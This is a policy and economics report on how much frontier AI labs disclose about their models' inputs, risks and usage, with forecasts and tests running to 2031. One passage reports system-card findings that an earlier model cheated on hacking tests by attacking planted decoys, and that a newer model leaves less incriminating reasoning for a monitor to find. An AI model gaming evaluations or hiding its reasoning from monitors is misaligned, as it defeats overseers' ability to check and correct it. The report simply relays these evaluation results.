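# Will frontier AI companies disclose more or less about their models? Evidence and forecasts to 2031

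## What AI companies disclose and what is being forecast

Companies that develop artificial intelligence publish some facts about their models and keep others secret. The choice matters most for foundation models, which *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) defines as general-purpose technologies that take large amounts of data and computing power to produce and can be used in many different applications. European Union law calls them general-purpose AI models. The most capable foundation models at any given time are called frontier models, and the companies that build them are called frontier labs. In late 2026 these include OpenAI, which released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Anthropic, which announced its newest model in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). The forecasting question is whether such labs will publish more or less about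 their models in 2031 than they do now.

Most disclosure comes in a few standard documents. A technical report resembles a research paper and covers how a company built a model and how well it performs. A system card, or model card, accompanies a model at release and covers its tests, risks and safeguards. These cards have grown long, and Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages (Willison, *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, 2026). A safety framework is a company's standing rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) places Astra at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity under the company's framework, the Preparedness Framework. Companies sometimes publish these documents late or not at all. Meta released no technical report for Llama 4, and Google was late with both the model card and the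 technical report for Gemini 2.5, according to *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI.

Some companies also release a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but the weights alone do not reveal which texts it was trained on or what the training cost. Stanford HAI therefore distinguishes openness (public weights) from transparency (disclosure of the company's practices). IBM and AI21 Labs offer both. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, disclosed little beyond the weights.

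### Three types of information, four kinds of recipient

Input disclosure covers the data, computing power, architecture and training methods used to make a model, and how much it cost. The Foundation Model Transparency Index (the Index), a Stanford-led study, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no disclosure indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) includes an unusually full cost breakdown from IBM, which put the cost of one small model at about $10 million. Data processing took $4 million, and the search for good training settings, the final pretraining run and later refinement took $2 million each. Of the 13 companies in the study, only IBM and Writer, a firm that sells to businesses, disclosed a cost.

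Risk disclosure covers dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour, safeguards and incidents. For the Astra card, OpenAI planted decoy targets inside very hard hacking exercises to test whether a model would cheat by attacking them. The older GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoys in 55.4% of attempts, while Astra did so in none. OpenAI also reported, less favourably, that Astra has more control than Sol over what appears in its written reasoning and is less likely to leave incriminating material there for a monitor to find.

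Usage disclosure covers who uses a model, for what, and with what effects. Wan and colleagues call Anthropic a leader in this area for its findings from one million consumer conversations and its analysis of the economic tasks people use Claude for, although Writer and IBM scored higher on the Index's usage-data indicators. They found that no company gave detailed statistics on how much people use its flagship model.

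A company can give any of this information to the public, customers, regulators or evaluators it has contracted. Disclosure to anyone but the public is private disclosure. Customers can obtain security documents or contract terms that outsiders never see. Evaluators can test a model before its release, but the public sees only what the company or the evaluator chooses to publish. OpenAI's Astra card includes results from Gray Swan, a firm that builds automated attack tools, and the November card for Mythos 5.2 covers a capability report by METR, an independent evaluation group, according to a review by Mowshowitz (2026), *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. Companies also commonly publish only part of a document. Anthropic's September 2026 card, for example, links to a redacted version of the company's August risk report.

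Different groups need different information. Researchers need training details to repeat a result, or to judge whether a model scored well on a test because the answers were in its training data. Authors and publishers want to know whether a company used their work, and how to refuse. It helps them to know the name of a company's web crawler, the program that collects pages, because a site owner can block a crawler by name. Business buyers look for change logs, data-retention rules and evidence that a model resists attack. Regulators need some of the input figures to know whom a rule covers. Bommasani and colleagues discuss legal thresholds based on the amount of computation used to build a model, which outsiders can't apply with confidence if the company keeps that amount secret.

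### GPT-3 in 2020 and GPT-6 Astra in 2026

Two OpenAI documents show the change in input disclosure most clearly. The older one, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), introduced GPT-3 and gave its size as 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, in 96 layers. It listed five training datasets and the share of each in the mixture: 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% from a collection called WebText2, 8% from each of two sets of books and 3% from Wikipedia. It also put the training computation at 3.14 × 10²³ operations, which a reader could check by multiplying six operations per parameter per token (a word or piece of a word) by 174.6 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens.

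In 2020, Brown and colleagues measured how much of each test had leaked into the training data. They acknowledged that a bug in their filter had let some of it through and that retraining would have cost too much. Five years later, none of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed this overlap. The 2020 paper also had gaps. It identifies the books in its dataset only as "two internet-based books corpora", which doesn't tell authors whether their books were included.

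The matching section of the Astra card, "Model Data and Training", is three short paragraphs long. OpenAI writes that Astra learned from "diverse datasets" and that the company filtered them, partly to reduce personal information. It then describes in general terms how reasoning models learn and adds a note about comparison scores. The section omits the parameter count, the data mixture and the amount of computation. OpenAI had already withheld such figures in its 2023 GPT-4 report, but its descriptions have since become less detailed. Nine months before Astra, OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) still named three kinds of source: the public internet, partner organisations, and the company's users, trainers and researchers.

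Some of the missing information appears in a separate document required by EU law. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated one day before the model's release, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, more than a billion images, and more than a million hours each of audio and video. It names OpenAI's crawler, GPTBot, and three earlier GPT models that generated synthetic training data, and confirms that OpenAI may train on people's conversations with ChatGPT. The disclosures go beyond the Astra card's training section in several places, but they are coarse. "More than 10 trillion" is the highest of three boxes on the form, and the box below it covers 1 billion to 10 trillion, a ten-thousandfold range. Common Crawl is the only public dataset OpenAI names, and the summary does not break down the training mixture by share. Anthropic also files such documents,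 including a *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

The Astra card does, however, disclose much more about risk than the GPT-3 paper. The GPT-3 paper covers malicious use and bias, and reports a test of whether people could spot machine-written news. The Astra card covers hacking, deception, teenage users, mental health, attacks hidden in web pages and unwanted communication between AI agents, and often gives figures for the previous model. OpenAI also keeps a dated log of corrections to the card.

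Research papers and system cards serve different purposes, which might explain some of the contrast but cannot explain most of it, because the Index counts public disclosures wherever they appear. For their 2025 flagship models, OpenAI and Anthropic each scored 0% on the Index's indicators for training data properties and computing power, but 60% on risks and 80% on safeguards built into the model.

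Anthropic's 2026 documents fit the same pattern. Its 319-page card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 describes the training data as a "proprietary mix" of public information, public and private datasets and synthetic data. *Behold Mythos!* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the models' parameter count, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. By November, such training summaries were familiar enough that Mowshowitz titled part of a review "The Usual Model Training Summary".

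### Why one verdict on transparency misleads

The Index's average fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, which supports a claim of overall decline, but the average combines these opposite movements. A biosecurity researcher can now read test results that had no counterpart in 2020, while a novelist looking for information about training data finds a form with the box for "more than 10 trillion" tokens ticked.

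An overall score also misses information that companies share privately. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), a non-profit coalition's review of 13 organisations, found that voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favour private disclosure. If a lab stops publishing its incident reports and sends fuller ones to a government office, the regulator learns more but the public learns less. Whether that is a loss depends on what the regulator does with the reports, which outsiders may be unable to judge. The report also found that the public has more information than ever on how people use AI, yet still does not know how common harms and serious incidents are.

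### What would count as recovery or erosion

Outsiders can check the forecast using the tests below, which compare what Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclose about their flagship models in December 2031 with what they published up to December 2026. If one of these companies is no longer at the frontier by then, the developer of the most capable public model outside the group replaces it.

| Type | It recovers if | It erodes if |
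|---|---|---|
| Input | at least two of the three labs publish figures for two or more of these: parameter count, amount of training data, data mixture, computation for the final training run | fewer labs than in 2026 publish a training-data summary that gives a size range and names at least one dataset or crawler |
| Risk | at least two labs publish risk test results at release and add either the code and prompts needed to repeat a test or a yearly count of serious incidents | fewer labs than in 2026 publish, at release, results for both risks and safeguards and the names of outside evaluators |
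| Usage | at least two labs publish yearly totals for use of their models, broken down by purpose and by country | fewer labs than in 2026 have published a study of how people use their products within the past twelve months |

The tests rely on named facts because the Index's indicators change between editions. Wan and colleagues wrote 55 of the 100 indicators from scratch for 2025 and kept only nine unchanged. The list may have changed again by 2031.

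The thresholds are a matter of judgement and are deliberately uneven. These labs already disclose almost nothing about inputs, so the test for erosion uses the legally required summaries, where disclosure can still fall. The test for recovery requires half of what the GPT-3 paper contained. A figure must be precise to one significant digit, which rules out "more than 10 trillion tokens". For risk and usage, which had no earlier high point, "recover" means growth past the present level into areas where disclosure is now rare. For example, only IBM, among the 13 companies in the 2025 Index, released a risk evaluation that outsiders could reproduce.

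If both conditions hold for the same type of disclosure, the result is mixed, and if neither holds, disclosure has stayed roughly the same. A document counts only if anyone can read it without a contract, and a redacted passage counts as absent. If a lab stops publishing incident reports on its website and sends them to a regulator instead, they no longer count in the table, and anyone scoring the forecast should record the change separately as private disclosure.

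## How disclosure has changed: three years of scores

The longest series of scores for AI companies' disclosure comes from the Stanford-led Index. The average was 37 out of 100 in October 2023, 58 in May 2024 and 40.69 in December 2025. These averages are not directly comparable, because between editions the researchers changed which companies they scored, how they collected the evidence and what they asked for. Among the nine companies scored in both of the last two editions, the average fell by about 6 points, compared with about 17 for the overall average.

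The 2025 edition, which Wan and colleagues published in a peer-reviewed journal in 2026, still had the latest scores as of early December that year. The scores cover each company's flagship model as of May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, so they are a poor guide to what the companies publish about their current models. Wan and colleagues also gathered most of their evidence before August 2025, when EU law began to require public summaries of training data. They expect that rule to raise scores in later editions.

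### How a company earns points

A company earns one point for each of the 100 indicators it satisfies. In the 2025 edition, 34 of them are "upstream" and concern what goes into a model, including data, computing power and cost. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its architecture, its tested risks and how the company released it. The remaining 36 are "downstream" and cover who uses the model, what the company allows and how it responds when something goes wrong. The domains roughly match input, risk and usage disclosure. However, parameter count, an input figure, falls in the model domain, and the downstream domain includes many policy documents that contain no information about actual use.

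Each indicator is worth one point, with no partial credit. To earn the point for basic model properties, a company has to disclose all of the model's size, architecture, components, and input and output types. Publishing terms of use, which all 13 companies did in 2025, earns as much as disclosing the computation used for the final training run, which only IBM and Writer did. A company can therefore stop disclosing important facts, start disclosing easier ones, and keep the same score.

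Two members of the team independently score every indicator for every company. In 2025 that meant 1,300 decisions, and the scorers agreed on 89.4% of them, up from about 85% in both earlier editions. They settled the other 138 by discussion. The high agreement rate suggests that scorers judge the same evidence consistently, but it is a weaker guide to whether they had all the evidence.

Companies then see their draft scores and can reply. In 2025 the average company clarified, corrected or updated its disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.71 points as a result. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Replying can therefore raise a company's score by more than the average change among the nine matched companies.

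The team has collected evidence differently for each edition. In 2023 the researchers searched public documents themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to write their own reports, with one answer per indicator, and 14 did. In 2025 they approached 23 companies and only seven agreed, so the team wrote reports for six more. For those six, it also used an AI agent to search the same sources. On average, the agent found information the researchers had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information they had found on eight. Manual searches evidently overlook a good deal, which probably lowered the scores in 2023, when the team relied on them alone.

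### Why scores rose in 2024

The 2024 edition used the same 100 indicators as the first, so the 21-point rise did not come from an easier test. All eight companies scored in both years improved, by 19 points on average, according to the 2024 *Foundation Model Transparency Index* website from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM). AI21 gained 50 points, the model-sharing platform Hugging Face gained 32, Amazon gained 29 and OpenAI gained one.

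Much of the rise came from the new reports, in which companies published information that had not been public before, on an average of 16.6 indicators each. For example, AI21 states in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) that it trained its Jurassic-2 model on 1.2 trillion tokens, and the accompanying note records that it disclosed the figure as part of the Index. Other gains were less substantial. Several companies earned points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data.

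The companies' answers were real disclosure, since anyone could now read them. But the companies were responding to a questionnaire from a well-known university, and they could stop answering.

### How much of the 2025 fall is real

The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% to 30%, according to the website for Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company told the researchers that its team was too busy. Another said that this type of transparency did not suit a business that sells to enterprises, although the three highest scorers in 2025 also sell to enterprises.

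About 11 points of the 17-point fall in the average came from changes in which companies were scored. Five companies from the 2024 edition dropped out. They had averaged about 63, and one of them had that year's top score of 85. Four companies joined in 2025: DeepSeek (32), Alibaba (26), and xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney (14 each). The newcomers' low scores help show how much the industry discloses now, since DeepSeek and xAI build prominent models, but they cannot show that any company disclosed less than before.

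The remaining nine companies allow a fairer comparison. The last column follows Stanford CRFM (2025), which lists who wrote each report.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Change, 2024 to 2025 | Author of 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | +31 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | +16 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | −2 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | −5 | Index team |
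| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | −6 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | −9 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | −14 | Company |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | −29 | Company |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | −37 | Index team |
| **Average of the nine** | – | **55.3** | **49.2** | **−6.1** | |

AI21's 2024 score of 75 is its 2023 score plus its 50-point gain. In one passage, Wan and colleagues give lower 2025 scores for Anthropic (43) and Meta (28) than those in the table, but only the table's scores fit the published average of 40.69.

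Scores fell at seven of the nine companies, and the median change was also −6. The average depends heavily on individual companies. It is about −11 without IBM and about −2 without Mistral. Mistral's fall is also the hardest to interpret, because the researchers scored an open-weight model, Mistral 7B, in 2024 and a closed one, Medium 3, in 2025. Mistral had also stopped writing its own report.

That last change greatly affects the comparison. Of the nine companies, only Mistral and Anthropic wrote a report in 2024 but not in 2025. The average for the other seven fell only 1.9 points, from 56.0 to 54.1, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset most of the losses at the other five. IBM's score rose partly because it filled in the form carefully. Wan and colleagues found that almost all its answers follow the format of the sample answers they supplied.

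Of the 13 companies scored in 2025, those that wrote their own reports averaged 54 and the rest averaged 25. Some of this gap exists because outsiders can't find everything a company could report. On 59% of the upstream indicators, only companies that had written their own reports scored. But the companies that declined to write one also seem to be more secretive in general. Wan and colleagues checked this with six indicators that a report should not affect, because they depend on something inherently public, such as open weights or a change log. Companies that wrote their own reports satisfied an average of 4.6 of the six, and the others 3.5.

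The team also altered, split or merged 36 existing indicators, besides adding 55 new ones and leaving nine unchanged. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for any clear description of several capabilities, however general, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. A few became easier. Companies need to name only their five largest data sources of each kind, and a company that lacks energy figures because its cloud supplier holds them can earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier. Overall, the changes probably lowered scores, but Wan and colleagues do not provide a rescoring of the 2024 reports under the 2025 rules, which would show by how much.

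The three labs the forecast follows (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI) averaged 41.3 in 2023, 49.0 in 2024 and 40.7 in 2025. They ended about where they started, though the 2025 test was probably harder. Anthropic rose 10 points over the period and OpenAI fell 13. Among the six companies that appear in every edition, Meta and OpenAI had the two highest scores in 2023 and the two lowest in 2025.

Disclosure at the established companies probably fell between 2024 and 2025, though by less than even the matched scores suggest. There are only three averages, and they come from two sets of questions and three ways of collecting answers, so they can't be used to project a trend to 2031.

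### Facts that companies withdrew

Better evidence of a decline comes from companies that published a fact about one flagship model and withheld the same fact about a later one, because changes in the scoring rules cannot explain these cases. In 2024 AI21 disclosed that training had taken 6.00 × 10²³ operations, about twice the figure for GPT-3, and between 570,000 and 760,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity. It also estimated carbon emissions at between 2 and 300 tonnes. For its 2025 model, Jamba 1.6, AI21 gave none of these figures and no longer disclosed the size of the training data. It also described its hardware less precisely. It had listed 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google ones for the earlier model, but for Jamba 1.6 it reported "about 1,500 processors" split roughly 60:40 between the two makers.

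OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but did not name a provider in 2025. It also published less about how it enforces its usage rules. The GPT-4 system card described human reviewers, automated classifiers, and a sequence of warnings, suspensions and bans. For o3, Wan and colleagues found little more than a statement that the model can refuse to generate an image when a request may break the rules. Enforcement falls under safeguards, an area where OpenAI otherwise scores well.

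In its Llama 2 report, Meta set out the categories of harmful content it had trained the model to avoid, but it published no equivalent for Llama 4. Wan and colleagues also count a more debatable change against Meta. The company used to state how many chips it trained on (16,000 Nvidia A100s) and now gives the chip type and total processing time (7.38 million hours) but not the number of chips. The hours are more useful than the number of chips to outsiders estimating the training computation.

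These examples show that companies, even a high scorer such as AI21, do withdraw information, but not how often. Nine companies and nine unchanged indicators make 81 possible comparisons, and Wan and colleagues describe a selection of cases without fully counting losses and gains.

Companies did disclose more in some areas, including security. Most of the American companies in the Index had promised the Biden administration that they would protect their model weights from theft. At the end of 2024, 11 of the 16 companies that made this promise had published nothing about how they were keeping it. In 2025, 8 of the 13 companies in the Index disclosed their security measures, some of them because the researchers had asked.

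### What companies still withhold

In 2025, companies averaged 9.2 out of 34 points (27%) on upstream indicators, 13.8 out of 30 (46%) on model indicators and 17.8 out of 36 (49%) on downstream indicators. Midjourney and Mistral scored no upstream points, and Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI each scored three at most.

The smaller categories within each domain show more clearly how Anthropic, Google and OpenAI differ from the other companies. The table compares the three labs' average with the average for all 13 companies.

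| Category | All 13 companies | Anthropic, Google and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Properties of the training data | 15% | 0% |
| Usage data | 25% | 27% |
| Computing power | 26% | 4% |
| How the company acquired its data | 31% | 22% |
| Risks | 32% | 47% |
| Safeguards built into the model | 37% | 67% |
| Release | 69% | 75% |
| Acceptable-use policy | 69% | 80% |

Google, like OpenAI and Anthropic, discloses nothing about data properties, and its only point for computing power is for naming its provider. It discloses less than they do about risks (20%) and safeguards (40%). The overall averages for data properties and computing power are low, but the typical company scores even lower because IBM and Writer raise them. Without those two, the averages are 5% and 12%. Wan and colleagues add that the companies whose models are thought to have used the most computation disclose the least about it.

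Companies are more likely to report their models' capabilities than their risks. Twelve of the 13 reported capability results, but only AI21, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI reported risk results at release. All of these except AI21 also published evidence on how well their safeguards worked. Capability scores help to sell a model, as Wan and colleagues point out, and risk results could help someone sue over it. But the capability results are hard to interpret, because not even IBM disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests.

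The categories with the highest average scores include much that a company would publish anyway. Terms of use set out who is liable when something goes wrong, which helps a developer defend itself in court. Change logs help customers keep their products working.

Stanford University (2025) attributes the differences between companies mainly to how far each one chooses to prioritise disclosure, and less to incentives across the industry. The wide range of scores supports this view. IBM earned every upstream point and Mistral earned none, so nothing about the technology itself prevents disclosure. The argument is weaker for frontier labs. IBM's $10 million model competes for business customers, who tend to ask for such information. The five large companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, all scored between 31 and 46, and shared incentives seem to explain that similarity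 better than five independent choices do. If so, IBM's example is weak evidence of what OpenAI or Google would do.

### Other evidence from 2026

The Index has no scores for 2026, but other groups have published evidence on parts of the same question. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Seven experts graded each company using a file of evidence collected up to June 3, and the institute averaged their grades. For information sharing, Anthropic received B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind B−, and Meta D+. Alibaba, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai received D, and DeepSeek and Mistral D−. The three leading labs each received their best grade for information sharing, out of the six areas assessed.

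Anthropic's B+ and its 46 out of 100 on the Stanford Index differ mainly because the two studies measure different things. The institute's ten indicators for information sharing cover system prompts (the standing instructions a company gives its model), documents on how a model should behave, incident reporting, and participation in voluntary schemes, but none concerns training data or computing power. Some do not measure disclosure. One records whether a company endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence, and another tracks its position on AI safety laws. The institute's panel could also weigh the indicators as it liked, whereas Stanford's scorers apply fixed criteria to each point.

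Eight companies appear in both studies, and both studies rank Anthropic first and Google and OpenAI next. They disagree most clearly about DeepSeek, which ranks fourth of the eight in Stanford's scores but ties for last in the institute's grades. DeepSeek publishes its weights and some facts about its hardware and training, so it earned 44% of Stanford's points for computing power, more than any company except IBM and Writer. It earned no points for usage data or for monitoring after release. The institute's study leaves out inputs such as computing power, so it misses most of what DeepSeek discloses.

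Participation fell in this study as well. Only five of the nine companies returned the institute's survey, and xAI failed to return it for the first time since the first edition. Anthropic did reply, although it had not written a report for Stanford the year before. It evidently does not object to questionnaires in general, and may prefer questions about safety to questions about training.

Partnership on AI's 2026 review of 13 organisations found more public information than ever on how people use AI. This increase is compatible with the Index's 25% average for usage data, because a few detailed studies from companies such as Anthropic can greatly improve what the public knows while most of the industry still publishes nothing. Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) shows a record 362 reported AI incidents in 2025. The number could have risen because harm is spreading or because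 more people report it, and nobody can tell which without fuller figures from the companies.

The 2026 evidence on inputs agrees with the low scores of 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with the full account of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. For closed models, the best evidence concerns computing power. The research group Epoch AI records the training computation of notable AI models, and Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* shows that most of these figures are Epoch's own estimates rather than figures from the developers.

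*AI leaders say they want to be transparent* (Ritchie, 2026) reports that about half of the notable models have neither a reported nor an estimated figure for computation, and that most of the gaps are at the frontier. In Ritchie's timeline of the leading models, no developer had reported the computation for any model, and almost all of the leading models from the past year lack even a rough estimate. This suggests that outsiders now know less about the inputs to the best models than the Index's 2025 scores imply, because a score of zero doesn't reflect whether anyone can estimate the missing number.

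Where estimates exist, they can be wrong by a factor of 30 or more. If Epoch put a model at 10²⁶ operations, the true figure could be as low as 3 × 10²⁴ or as high as 3 × 10²⁷. Without the training figures, outsiders cannot work out how much progress has come from more computing power and how much from better methods. In *AI leaders say they want transparency*, Bachler (2026) explains that progress that depends on ever more computing power will run into limits on chips, electricity and planning permission, while progress from better methods may not, which would give governments far less time to react.

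Withholding this number saves the companies no effort. According to Ritchie, they already have to calculate it for regulators, so they could publish it the same day.

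## What economic theory and experiments predict about disclosure under competition

In 1981, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each set out a version of the argument that a company will disclose a fact if it can do so at no cost. Economists call this unravelling. Suppose that products range in quality from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and that each company knows its product's quality and can prove it. Buyers pay what they expect a product to be worth. If no company discloses anything, buyers value every product at 50, so companies above 50 gain by disclosing. Buyers then know that a silent company's product lies between 0 and 50, and they value it at 25. Companies between 25 and 50 now disclose too, so buyers value a silent company's product at 12.5. This continues until all but the very worst have disclosed.

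This happens only if disclosure has no downside for the company and buyers can trust what it discloses, know that it has the information, and treat silence as bad news. Frontier labs keep quiet about their training computation, so at least one of these conditions fails. It matters which one fails, because a law can make companies measure something or let inspectors check it, but cannot easily make a secret less useful to rivals.

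### What a cost of disclosure changes

Robert Verrecchia added a fixed cost of disclosure to the argument in 1983. It might be an auditor's fee or a proprietary cost, which is what a company loses when rivals learn something from its disclosure. In the simple version in Smith's Stanford teaching notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, a company discloses if its quality minus the cost is at least the average quality of the companies that don't disclose.

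Let c be the cost of disclosure and T the quality threshold above which companies disclose. The silent companies lie between 0 and T, so their average quality is T/2. A company at the threshold does equally well whether it discloses or stays silent, so T − c = T/2, which gives T = 2c.

| Cost of disclosure (c) | Companies that stay silent | What buyers pay for a silent company's product |
|---|---|---|
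| 0 | Only the very worst | 0 |
| 10 | Lowest 20% | 10 |
| 30 | Lowest 60% | 30 |
| 50 or more | All | 50 |

If disclosing costs 50, half of what the best product is worth, even the company selling that product won't disclose. Buyers already pay 50 for it when nobody discloses, so disclosing would raise its price by only 50, which is no more than the cost.

Disclosure also leaves the companies worse off as a group. It changes how much buyers value each product, but the average value stays at 50, so when c is 10, the 80% of companies that disclose each pay 10 for no collective gain. Smith points out that all the companies would prefer a binding promise of silence if they had to choose before learning their own quality. If the cost is proprietary, though, rivals may gain some of what the disclosing company loses, so silence that benefits the industry can still be bad for everyone else.

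In Verrecchia's theory, the weakest companies stay silent, whereas in AI the models that probably used the most computation are the most opaque. A disclosure cost that rises with the value of the secret can produce this pattern, but only if it rises steeply. If disclosure costs every company 20% of its quality, a company of quality 100 still keeps 80 by disclosing, and unravelling proceeds as before. The result changes if disclosing a product below 70 costs nothing, because nobody would bother to copy it, while disclosing a better one would lose the company more than the product is worth. Companies above 70 then stay silent. So do companies below about 47, because buyers cannot tell them from the strong ones and pay about 47 for any silent company's product. Only companies between those two levels disclose. Alfred Wagenhofer found equilibria of this kind in 1990, in a theory where good news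 can provoke a rival or some other party to act against the company. Similarly, in the 2025 Index, IBM and Writer disclosed far more about inputs than the frontier labs did.

Frontier labs also lose few sales by not disclosing inputs. A buyer can try a model, or read its test scores, without knowing how much computation went into it. Unravelling should therefore work better for capabilities, which buyers pay for and which nearly all companies in the Index disclose.

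In 1985, Ronald Dye offered a different explanation for silence. Some companies may have nothing to disclose, and buyers cannot tell them from companies that are hiding bad news. Suppose disclosure is free but one company in five has never measured its quality. Companies that have measured theirs can then stay silent if it is below about 31, because buyers allow for the chance that they have nothing to disclose. If half the companies have never measured their quality, the threshold rises to about 41.

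Dye's account cannot explain why labs withhold their training computation, which they must calculate for regulators. Smith argues more generally that when managers clearly have the information, a cost of disclosure is the likelier reason for withholding it. Dye's account fits risk disclosure better, because when a lab publishes no result for a dangerous capability, outsiders often can't tell whether it skipped the test or disliked the result. A rule that made labs run a given test would remove that doubt, and in Dye's theory it would increase disclosure even if publication stayed voluntary.

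### Why competition can push either way

Economists have found that the effect of competition on disclosure depends on who the competitors are and what they would learn. In 1990, Masako Darrough and Neal Stoughton modelled a company facing a single potential entrant. Good news raises the company's share price but may also attract the entrant. If entry is cheap, the entrant will probably come anyway, so the company may as well tell investors its good news. If entry is expensive, the entrant's decision can depend on what the company reveals, so the company may keep quiet. Entry at the frontier of AI is very expensive, which in this model favours secrecy about anything that would help an outsider judge whether entry would be profitable.

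Darrough (1993) models two established companies that compete with each other. Each decides in advance whether to commit to sharing what it learns about market demand or about its own costs. The table shows the outcomes when the companies compete by choosing how much to produce and when they compete by setting prices.

| Information | Companies choose quantities | Companies choose prices |
|---|---|---|
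| Market demand | Neither discloses | Both disclose |
| Own costs | Both disclose | Neither discloses |

The bottom row is easier to apply to AI. When a company reveals that its costs are low, a rival may produce less, which helps the company, or cut prices, which hurts it. AI companies commit to computing capacity years ahead and compete on price, so theory does not settle whether a lab gains by publishing the cost of a training run.

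Smith warns that such predictions are very sensitive to their assumptions, and suggests a simpler test of whether good news for the company is also good news for its rivals. If a lab announces a large technical lead, rivals may become less willing to invest, which gives the lab a reason to announce it. If it reports that demand for AI agents is growing quickly, it encourages rivals to invest. Details that would improve a competitor's own technology are useful to it however the companies compete, and Smith suggests that a fixed cost may describe the effect of disclosing them well enough. Data mixtures and training methods are details of this kind, so Verrecchia's theory, with a steeper cost at the top, is a better guide to input disclosure than Darrough's.

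In *A Simple Structural Estimator of Disclosure Costs*, Cheynel and Liu (2016) estimated that companies' disclosure costs were higher where existing and potential competition was stronger. This supports the common intuition that competition discourages disclosure, but only indirectly, because they infer the costs from how often companies disclose and what they report, assuming that Verrecchia's theory is correct.

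### Do people treat silence as bad news?

Unravelling also depends on how the audience interprets silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tests this in a laboratory game. A sender learns a number from 1 to 5 and either reports it truthfully or stays silent. A receiver then guesses the number. Receivers earn more for accurate guesses, and senders earn more when the guess is high. If everyone reasons as the theory assumes, senders report every number above 1, and receivers guess 1 whenever they get no report.

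In Jin and colleagues' experiment, senders disclosed high numbers and withheld low ones, but they withheld more than the theory predicts. Many receivers guessed too high when they received no report. Senders' beliefs about these guesses were accurate on average, so they had good reason to stay silent. The receivers' lack of scepticism appeared when players did not get repeated feedback.

Many companies can stay silent even when buyers are only modestly trusting. In the earlier example, where product quality ranges from 0 to 100, suppose half of buyers take silence to mean average quality and the other half draw the correct inference. When disclosure is free, the lowest third of companies stay silent, compared with almost none when all buyers infer correctly. When disclosure costs 10, the silent share rises from 20% to about 47%.

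People who use AI models rarely get feedback that would make them more suspicious when a company withholds information. A player in the experiment can see the hidden number after a round, but a customer may never learn what was in a model's training data or which safety test the company left out. Large business customers can ask for the information privately and regulators can demand it, so neither has to guess. The experimental result applies best to the general public, who probably penalize companies least for silence.

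Buyers must also be able to trust what companies disclose. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains why this is hard for training data. A model can memorise a text without ever reproducing it, so failing to extract a book from the model does not show that the developer left the book out. Questioning a model also cannot reveal whether people consented to the use of their data. Technical methods can help to check that a developer used the data it listed, but it is much harder to check that the list is complete. This weakens the incentive to disclose, because a lab that had used only licensed material would struggle to prove it and so could not fully distinguish itself from a lab that falsely claimed the same.

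Risk results are in principle easier to check, because an outside evaluator with access to the model can repeat a test. In practice, the evaluator also needs the lab's prompts and code, which almost no labs release.

### What happened when trade secrets became more valuable

Proprietary costs are hard to measure, since companies don't publish what their secrets are worth. Li, Lin and Zhang (2018), in *Trade Secrets Law and Corporate Disclosure*, got around this by using the fact that US states adopted the inevitable disclosure doctrine at different times. Under this doctrine, a court can stop an employee from joining a rival if the new job would inevitably lead the employee to reveal trade secrets. Rivals that can no longer learn secrets by hiring people should rely more on what a company publishes, which raises the proprietary costs of publishing.

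The study looked at whether companies named their customers. A company always knows who its customers are, and their names are more useful to competitors than to most other readers. This helps rule out that managers lacked the information or were mainly hiding poor performance from shareholders. The study and Tan (2019), in *Deciding How Much To Disclose*, report that companies disclosed less about their customers' identities after their state's courts adopted the doctrine. The sample covered more than 28,000 firm-years (each is one company in one year) from 1994 to 2010. Li and colleagues found a stronger response where the threat of entry was higher and industries were more volatile, both of which describe AI fairly well. The response was weaker among companies that depended more on outside finance, which also describes several AI companies.

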